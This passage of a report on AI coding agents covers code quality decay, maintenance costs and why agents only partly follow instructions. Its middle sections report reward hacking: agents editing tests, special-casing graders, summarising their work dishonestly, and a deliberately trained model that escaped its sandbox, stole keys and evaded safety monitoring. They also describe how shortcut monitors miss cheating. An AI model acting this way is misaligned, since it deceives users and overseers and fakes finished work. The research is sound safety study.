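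Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It used a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, although one small helper function could have handled them all.

The researchers also measured 473 human-run Python projects. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects.

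The agents' erosion grew about five times as fast per step, but that comparison is less fair because each step in the benchmark adds a feature, while a saved change in a human project may correct one line. Most of the human projects are also established software, where one large function makes up a smaller share of the whole than in a new program.

#### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried to improve the code through the prompt. One version listed wasteful habits to avoid, and another told the agent to write a plan first. The list had the larger effect on quality:

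| Model | Erosion, plain prompt → list | Verbosity, plain prompt → list | Steps passing every test, plain prompt → list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With the list, the code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was less eroded than the average human project. But the agents' code started out better and mostly got worse as they added features. Only GPT-5.4 with the list ended with better code than it started with. The two prompts raised the cost per step by about 12% on average.

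It is harder to tell whether the list makes programs less correct. GPT-5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is a difference of 11 steps out of 196. The plain-prompt figures also come from each model's best run, so the other prompts look worse by comparison if that run was partly lucky.

It is also not certain that sprawling code causes later failures. SlopCodeBench doesn't test agents on the same tasks starting from a well-organised version of the program, so it can't separate the effect of bad structure from the growing difficulty of the tasks. The two studies that compared starting points found that common measures of complexity did not predict when an agent's code would make the next task fail. However, their chains of tasks were much shorter, and the harm from a 240-line function may take longer to appear.

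### Whether maintenance can cancel the early gains

If agents write code faster but the code takes more work to maintain, a team could end up slower than before. The consultant James Shore illustrates this with a simple model in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*. In the model, each month that a team spends writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. As code accumulates, maintenance takes a growing share of the team's time, and after 31 months less than half is left for new features.

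Suppose the team then adopts an agent that multiplies the team's output by s, and each piece of new code takes c times as long to maintain as before. A month of feature work now creates s × c times as much future maintenance. If output doubles and each piece of code takes twice as long to maintain, that is four times as much. To keep the load from growing faster than before, c must be at most 1/s, so if the team writes code twice as fast, each piece must take no more than half as long to maintain.

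Shore introduces the agent in month 36. If output and maintenance per piece of code both double, the team is back to its old pace after about five months and then becomes slower than it would have been without the agent. If output doubles and the code is no harder to maintain than before, the team is back to its old pace after 19 months. Giving up the agent later doesn't solve the problem, because the extra code still needs maintenance.

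The 10 and 5 days are illustrative, and Shore says the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. Other assumptions matter more. In Shore's examples, the agent speeds up writing new code but not maintenance. If it also halved the time needed for bug fixes and upgrades, the team would save as much time as if the code were half as hard to maintain, and the gain would last. Shore mentions this possibility at the end. Shore also assumes that the team maintains every line forever, although real teams delete features, leave minor bugs alone and sometimes rewrite a program.

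Comparing with the old pace also makes the gains look shorter-lived than they are, because a team without an agent would keep slowing down too. In the 19-month case, the team with the agent takes more than three years to fall behind where it would otherwise have been, and it delivers extra features until then. Those features may be worth the later slowdown, especially to a young company that needs a product quickly.

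The benchmarks give only hints about c, the important unknown. On the 325 tasks in SWE-Maintain that agents solved completely from both starting points, they used about 3% more text when working on their own code than on human-written code. That suggests c is close to 1 when the earlier work is sound and an agent does the maintenance. In SlopCodeBench, the cost of a step more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but the programs had also grown, and there was no human-written version for comparison.

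Shore's model is about a team's working time, but none of these studies timed people working on agent-written code. Patel and colleagues considered having human developers do the second task but would have needed to recruit too many. Pan and colleagues studied only agents continuing their own work. The results could be worse for people, who may need an afternoon to understand a 240-line function that an agent reads in seconds. They could also be better, since a developer who knew the python_unidiff library might have noticed the missing line endings and fixed both functions.

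## How training can reward something other than the intended behaviour

Developers want models to write code that still works, and is still easy to change, a year after a maintainer merges it. They can't measure that during training, when a model makes a huge number of attempts and each one needs a score. So they reward something they can check immediately, usually whether a set of tests passes. This makes the model good at passing tests and, most of the time, better at writing software.

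### From an intention to a trained habit

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The developer chooses tasks, for example bugs from existing projects.
2. The developer defines a reward, a number that a program can calculate for each attempt. For a bug fix, it might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The model attempts each task several times, with varying results.
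4. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same cycle for ChatGPT. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI says it is difficult to choose the right set of signals.

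The developer's intention affects training only through the choice of tasks and reward. Training then uses only the scores, so it treats two attempts with the same score alike. If the reward were based on the three login tests in the auth.ts example, the patch that locks out every user would score as high as a proper fix, and training would make both more likely. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

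Training tasks can also omit part of what engineers intend. If every task ends with a single patch, training does not reward the model for writing code that makes the next patch easier.

### How a rare shortcut becomes common

Suppose that 10% of an untrained model's attempts at a bug are true fixes, 2% are shortcuts that pass the tests, and 88% fail. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of every passing attempt relative to the failing ones. After one round, the three groups are in the proportion 20 : 4 : 88, so true fixes make up 18% of attempts and shortcuts 3.6%. The failures shrink with each round, but there are always five true fixes for every shortcut. Once the failures have vanished:

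share of shortcuts = s / (s + t) = 2 / (2 + 10) ≈ 17%

Here s and t are the starting shares of shortcuts and true fixes. On a harder bug, where true fixes start at only 0.1% of attempts, the same formula gives 2 / 2.1, or about 95%.

| | Attempts that pass | True fixes | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier bug, before training | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Easier bug, after seven rounds | 95% | 79% | 16% |
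| Easier bug, no failures left | 100% | 83% | 17% |
| Harder bug, before training | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harder bug, after seven rounds | 73% | 3% | 70% |
| Harder bug, no failures left | 100% | 5% | 95% |

A developer who looks only at the pass rate sees complete success on both bugs. Training made true fixes more common, even on the harder bug, where they rose from 0.1% to 5%, but it also made shortcuts more common.

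The calculation assumes that every passing attempt gets the same boost, that shortcuts pass the tests just as true fixes do, and that the model learns nothing from other tasks. These assumptions don't hold exactly in real training. Some procedures give a larger boost to whichever passing approach is already more common, which would favour true fixes on the easier bug and shortcuts on the harder one. Skills learned on other bugs could make true fixes more frequent, but shortcuts learned elsewhere could also carry over. The percentages therefore don't predict how any real model would behave, but they show why hard tasks are the most dangerous to train on when the tests are weak.

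If a task's tests are wrong and reject every true fix, t is zero, and training on that task rewards only shortcuts and lucky guesses. Training tasks could well have faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

### Measuring shortcuts with impossible tasks

Test results alone don't show how often agents take shortcuts, because a shortcut passes the tests just as a fix does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with tasks that an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different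 result for the same input.

The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tasks by running the project's original fix and an empty patch against each one, and discarded any task that either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and after each submission they received a report of what had failed. The researchers instructed them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

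GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting ones. Agents cheated much less often on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off version.

Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Such code can be harder to spot in review because the test files look untouched.

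The conditions of the test made a large difference:

| Change | Tasks | Share passed by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% → 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% → 38% |
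| Tests hidden from the agent | Both SWE-bench versions | Near zero |

Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, honest tasks, because they could no longer check their work.

The 76% measures how often GPT-5 passed tests that conflicted with the request. It doesn't show how often GPT-5 would cheat on everyday jobs, most of which have an honest solution. The drop from 54% to 9% suggests that many of the shortcuts came from having no accepted way to give up, although offering one helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Some passes may also have been honest mistakes. One agent justified following an altered test as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it was making an excuse or had misread the task.

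### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

Agents also take shortcuts on tasks that they could do properly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, it took shortcuts in roughly 30% of runs, including every run of one task.

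METR suggests that the model gamed the scoring more on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring program. The tasks were also harder, and the harness was different. In one task, which called for very fast numerical code, o3 submitted code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed, and that also interfered with the timing.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the numerical task matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it consistently said its shortcut was acceptable, so it may have misread those requests. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks and rewards good scores, and it knew of only one person who had cheated in the same way.

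These counts are probably too low. METR looked for cheating in two ways, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records. When it tried both on an older Claude model, each method missed cases that the other found.

METR studied finished models, so its results cannot show that training caused the habit. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to showing this because it compares four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning. The paper tests each model in eight situations where the model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The model can report the problem or make up an answer that a loose automatic check will accept.

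In all four pairs, the later model took such shortcuts more often than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding situations, to about four times the earlier rate, and by 43% in the others. All of these models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, which fits the explanation that they learned to satisfy checks. But some of the increase comes from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated situations to exploit anything.

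Figures for 2026 models come mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers publish their own test results. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of impossible tasks on which two models took a shortcut:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
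| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview took shortcuts on a smaller share of the coding problems than any earlier Claude model, but it still took them on one in five problems when the prompt told it not to. These figures cannot be compared with those from ImpossibleBench, which uses different tasks.

### When the habit spreads beyond the training tasks

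A larger worry than edited tests is that rewarding small cheats could teach a model something more general, such as doing whatever gets a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that this can happen. They list sabotage of code and of human oversight among the behaviours that can become more common after a model has been trained with rewards it could get by cheating.

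*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which MacDiarmid also worked on. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's training environments, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat. Each environment is a kind of task together with its scoring program.

The resulting model, named Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat on them. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it also broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and keys, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the same model had never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

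Hacker-Opus misbehaved only when this could raise its score. In evaluations without an obvious grader it appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. An engineer who tried it on a few ordinary tasks might therefore notice nothing wrong.

Qi and colleagues deliberately chose bad training environments, so their experiment shows what careless training could produce but doesn't measure any Claude model on sale. The comparison with the untrained model also doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of much more reinforcement learning. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking plausibly contributed to real incidents in which AI models attacked outside systems.

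One remedy is to ask for the cheating in the training prompts, a method called inoculation prompting. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when asked, rather than as a general habit. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training a model on examples of test hacking with prompts that requested the hacks, and the model did not learn to hack. According to the blog's summary of related work, Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that the method can keep narrow bad training from spreading to other behaviour, and Azarbal and colleagues found that it can reduce reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

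Developers have trouble telling in advance which prompt will work, and in some experiments the protection weakened as training went on. This method also leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model still spends part of its training practising shortcuts instead of learning to fix bugs.

### When the reward is a person's approval

Tests cannot check whether an explanation is clear or a design is sensible, so developers use preference training for qualities like these. They collect people's ratings of answers, or their choices between two answers, and reward the model for giving the kind of answer people prefer. The model therefore learns to give answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong ones.

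This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. An update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the new version on 25 April. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

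The data from the feedback buttons had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI says that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. An engineer asks for an opinion on a design that has a serious flaw. A frank answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward and accuracy for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.66. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.64. Once approval counts for more than about 44%, training starts to favour flattery, even if nobody decided that flattery was good.

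The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, as would be expected if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI presented this account as an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so the buttons may not have been the main cause. The case still matters for coding agents because replacing tests with a reviewer's opinion does not remove the problem. METR expects similar hacking under that arrangement, with models learning to convince the reviewer that their work is good.

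### Equal scores and different behaviour

Training can also go wrong when the reward contains no identifiable mistake. Many different models can earn the same score on a developer's tasks, so the score gives no reason to prefer one of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, well before coding agents existed. A training process is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use.

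The two functions that tidied discount codes were a small example of this, but differences between trained models are much harder to find. Hacker-Opus is an extreme case because it was indistinguishable from a well-behaved model in evaluations without a visible grader.

More varied tests can rule out some of the unwanted versions, and sometimes they catch one before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to appear in both ChatGPT and Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't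 Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

OpenAI wanted neither behaviour, but its training produced both in a model that was nearly ready to ship. Jain's explanation does not identify the cause, so faulty rewards are only one possibility. OpenAI also deserves credit for stopping the release because of unwelcome results from its own tests. With GPT-4o, it had overruled its testers' doubts because the measurements looked good.

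### Whether better training is solving the problem

There is decent evidence that developers can reduce these rates. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, although they were more capable. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's June system card, in which a model summarised its own coding work dishonestly at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper, so the choice of comparison may explain some of the difference, but the difference is very large.

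Anthropic also looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify continuing its task. It had found this behaviour while investigating incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Biased reasoning has generally become rarer in Anthropic's released models over time. When the researchers added more training environments designed to teach good conduct, the behaviour became rarer still on an evaluation they had kept out of training.

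Progress has been uneven. Claude Mythos 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, did unusually badly on these measures, and Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

Low rates of misbehaviour in tests may also be less reassuring than they look. OpenAI reports that, at stages during their training, several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. Such a model could behave well in an evaluation because it has worked out that good behaviour scores well there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

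Engineers can have a monitor look for shortcuts during training and score them as failures. How well this works depends on which shortcuts the monitor misses. For the harder bug, 0.1% of attempts were true fixes and 2% were shortcuts. If the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each shortcut, shortcuts receive less reward on average than true fixes. With the same doubling as before, true fixes overtake them in the eleventh round and keep gaining. But if the monitor always recognises half the kinds of shortcut and never the other half, the unrecognised kinds, which start at 1% of attempts, are rewarded as much as true fixes. They end up as 1 / 1.1, or 91%, of all attempts, while the monitor reports no cheating.

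The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. The shortcuts they missed included some with a plausible written justification. METR warns that punishing the cheating a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

METR thinks that using the monitor to find and repair weaknesses in the scoring program, instead of punishing the model, would be more robust but more difficult. A repaired test no longer rewards the shortcut, whether or not the monitor would have noticed it next time. But somebody has to find and fix the fault in each environment, and training on hard tasks becomes slower. If every shortcut were blocked, the model would at first earn a reward on the harder bug only once in a thousand attempts.

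## Why instructions only partly control a deployed model

Repairing a training environment helps only the next model, so an engineer whose current agent keeps finishing without running the tests will usually add a line such as "always run the tests" to the project's instructions. The agent will then probably run the tests more often, but it may still skip them on some tasks because other influences on its behaviour can outweigh the instruction.

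### Where an agent's instructions come from

On a job like the discount-code fix, the influences might look like this:

| Source | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | A habit of writing long explanations |
| Provider's instructions (the system prompt) | The harness's maker | "Keep final replies short" |
| Harness | The harness's maker | Which tools exist, and which old text to drop |
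| Project instruction files | The team | "Run the full test suite before you finish" |
| The user's request | The engineer | "Quick fix please, skip the slow tests" |
| Text the agent reads while working | Anyone who can write it | A note in an old file: "copy this function, don't import it" |

Training has already shaped the model's weights when the job starts. The harness joins the written instructions into one prompt, with markers that show where each part came from. Here the team's file and the engineer's request conflict over the tests, and the model has to favour one.

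Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, built 32 coding tasks that each contained one deliberate contradiction between two sources, and recorded which source eight models followed:

| Conflict | Followed more often | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against project file | System prompt | 61–94% of cases |
| User's request against project file | User's request | 67–96% |
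| User's request against system prompt | Depends on the model | 40–64% for the user |

The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, and the models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the newest. But no model followed the same source every time, and the models usually followed another source over the team's own file. An engineer may be entitled to override that file for one job, but the result is more worrying for rules that a company wants every employee's agent to follow.

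Some rules never reach the model. Many open-source projects keep their policy on AI contributions in a guide that the harness doesn't load automatically. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four combinations of model and harness on 106 issues from 49 such projects. The agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs. In projects that ban AI contributions, no agent declined the work unless the researchers intervened. Even when the researchers copied the ban into the file that the harness does load, three of the four combinations never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. The test counted a finished patch with a description as a submission. In ordinary use a person often decides whether to send the patch, so some of these agents may only have prepared a patch that their user was not allowed to submit.

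### Why a rule changes the odds

A language model uses the whole prompt to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. An instruction is part of that prompt, so adding one changes the probabilities, but nothing in the model checks the output against the instruction and rejects violations.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how often Claude Code follows a simple instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan put the instruction in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. Without the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in none of 524 functions. With the instruction at the top of a 250-line file, it wrote the comment in 67.7% of 529 functions but still omitted it from about a third.

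McMillan also varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around, and added a second file that contradicted it. None of these changes detectably affected compliance, although the experiment could have missed effects of a few percentage points. The coding task mattered far more, with compliance at 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised a sidebar. Tidying an instruction file to get an agent to follow one rule may therefore help little, at least if the rule is as easy as this one.

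### Obeying many rules at once

Suppose a team has 20 rules and its agent obeys each one on 98% of tasks. If the rules are independent, the chance that it obeys all of them on a given task is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Suppose an agent obeys each of 20 rules on 98% of tasks. If breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the agent obeys all 20 on about two-thirds of tasks. But the failures may not be independent. The share of tasks on which the agent obeys every rule could be as low as 60%, if no two failures fall on the same task, or as high as 98%, if the failures always fall on the same tasks.

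In practice, failures cluster in certain tasks. Ding and colleagues' main benchmark has 217 coding tasks with about 33 checks each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of the checks and passed every check on 28.1% of tasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed every check on about 0.6% of tasks. One likely reason for the clustering is that a single mistake, such as never opening a required file, breaks several rules at once.

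A longer list can also make each rule harder to keep. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word, a number of paragraphs, and words to use or avoid. A program checked every rule. The share of essays that obeyed all of them fell quickly:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
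| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Calculation: 98% per rule, independent | 82% | 67% | 45% | 20% |

If Sonnet 5 obeys each rule independently, its 93.8% rate of obeying all 10 rules means it obeys each one 99.4% of the time, while its 23.8% rate with 40 rules means only 96.5%. The rules Eliav added to the longer lists were easier ones about single words, so the average rule should have become easier to obey. Essays are a severe test, though, because every rule applies to the same short text, whereas many rules in a real project file are irrelevant to any one patch. Also, none of the five models is a current flagship.

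Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message did not reliably improve compliance. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised compliance with individual rules for two models, lowered it for two, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

Kutomanov (2026) reviews earlier measurements in *Instruction Capacity* and gives a reason to check answers with a program rather than a judging model. When Harada and colleagues (2025) gave ten instructions at once, 65.7% of answers followed all of them according to a judging model, but only 21.3% did according to a program. Ding and colleagues used judging models, so their 28.1% may be too high.

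### Instructions during a long session

*SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite keep following a user's requirements over a 50-turn conversation. According to Kutomanov, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with one requirement, and by more than 38% with several. When the user replaced a requirement halfway through, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before.

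McMillan found a decline in coding sessions too. Each further function that the agent wrote lowered the odds of the "// @tracked" comment by 5.6% on average, but the decline varied widely between tasks. When the agent built an analytics page, the comment appeared in 98% of the interface components among its first three functions, but in only 14% of those from the sixteenth function on. When it added a login system, there was no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis and recommends that others try to reproduce it.

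Stronger models may follow instructions more consistently. In Ding and colleagues' tests, most models broke more rules in longer sessions, but Opus 4.5 did not. Reminders also seem to work. Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that leading models drift from their usual manner of responding in long coding sessions, and that one corrective message restored it in nearly all of them. A harness can insert such reminders automatically, which also helps when it has replaced the early conversation with a summary.

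### Why instruction files keep growing

Teams often respond to a broken rule by writing another one. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, June 2026) is a plan, with no results yet, to study how instruction files change. The researchers intend to sort changes from a collection of more than 10,000 into corrections and enhancements, and to compare the quality of the code that agents write between one change and the next. The comparison will be hard to interpret because a team may edit its file when the agent is doing badly, so they plan to report associations, not causes.

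In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life, and the median file ended with 39. Teams seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were deleted in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file, and the files grew again afterwards.

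Adding a rule is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what it does. Suppose the shop's file has the lines "Run all tests before you finish" and "Never report success while a test fails". Deleting either line alone might change nothing, because the other still makes the agent run the tests. Each line would then look useless, but deleting both could bring back the problem they were added to fix. To rule out every overlap among 39 instructions, a team would have to test up to 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion.

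Chakrabarti suggests recording the reason for each rule in a comment that maintainers can read but the agent never sees. In an artificial test, AI models maintained instructions for short writing tasks over 51 rounds. The instructions ended up 211% longer than a reference list without comments, but only 1.4% longer with them. Compliance was 44% with both versions, so the extra rules did no measurable harm in this test. In a small trial on real repositories, pruning with the help of comments improved compliance by 17.7%. The growth of instruction files is well documented, but Chakrabarti's claim that they grow until agents stop functioning goes beyond this evidence.

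### The same model under 35 harness releases

An agent can also change when nobody has edited an instruction or retrained the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured this in their Qwen Code experiment. They kept the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that no provider could update it, and ran all 50 bug fixes twice on each release of Qwen Code.

The share of bugs solved varied between 23% and 39% across releases, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases had the best score. The amount of text the agent processed per task rose by over 70%. In one release, the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. The agent processed 52% more text than with the previous day's release but solved the same share of bugs. Both changes had passed all the project's automatic tests, which check whether the harness runs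 correctly, not how well the agent performs.

Chance accounts for some of the variation. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies that chance typically moves a release's score by about 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone can't explain a range of 16 points. But it could explain a jump from 27% to 34% between consecutive releases, one of the largest gains, since a difference of that size should turn up once or twice in 34 comparisons. The researchers also stopped every task after ten minutes, which may have lowered the scores of later releases that took more steps. The study is good evidence that harness changes affect results, but it covers one harness and a modest model, so it doesn't show that harness development generally is wasted.

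Users get these changes quickly. During the period studied, Codex had about 12 releases a week and OpenCode 18. Many harnesses update automatically unless the user opts out.

### Tracing a drop in quality

When an ordinary program breaks, an engineer can usually repeat the failure and undo recent changes until it stops. A coding agent's output is partly random, so one failure after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. If every attempt were independent, a tester would need about 2,900 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. No user runs that many attempts, and few test suites are that large.

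The model and its harness often change together. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the comment rule in 82% of the functions it wrote, compared with 54.9% for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 required a newer version of Claude Code, which also turned on a different way of reasoning, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the model.

Instructions in a prompt can also affect one another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, described a similar problem in earlier machine learning systems with the phrase "changing anything changes everything". In those systems, altering one input can change the weight that training gives to all the others. A coding agent's weights stay fixed during use, but adding a line to the prompt can still change how the model responds to the existing lines.

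All three difficulties affected Claude Code in spring 2026, when users complained that its coding had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the model's weights:

| Change | Where | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Harness setting | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Older reasoning discarded on every round | Harness bug | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
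| Word limits on replies | System prompt | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it told users about the change. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible, but enough complained that it restored the old one. This change and the reasoning bug overlapped for almost two weeks, so undoing only one of them would have left some users dissatisfied.

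Each change reached different users at different times, and at first the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and not all staff were using the same version as the public. Engineers detected the harm from the word limits only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, and even then they blamed the limits combined with other prompt changes.

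Outsiders could see that Claude's behavior had changed but not why. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code before editing it to editing first. Anthropic has a reason to defend its models, and its account does not confirm every claim in the audit. But the account identifies specific mistakes and dates that fit the reported problems.

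Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. Automated review may also help. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the related repositories, it found the reasoning bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

### Choosing a repair

An engineer or provider who wants to correct an agent's behaviour can intervene in four places. The times below are rough:

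| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the instructions | Minutes | Sessions that load the new text | May weaken other rules, and the file grows |
| Change the harness | Hours to weeks | Everyone who installs the release | May raise costs or hurt other tasks |
| Add a fixed software check | Hours, if a program can recognise the fault | Every case the program recognises | May block good work, or be satisfied without the job being done |
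| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new model | May change unrelated behaviour |

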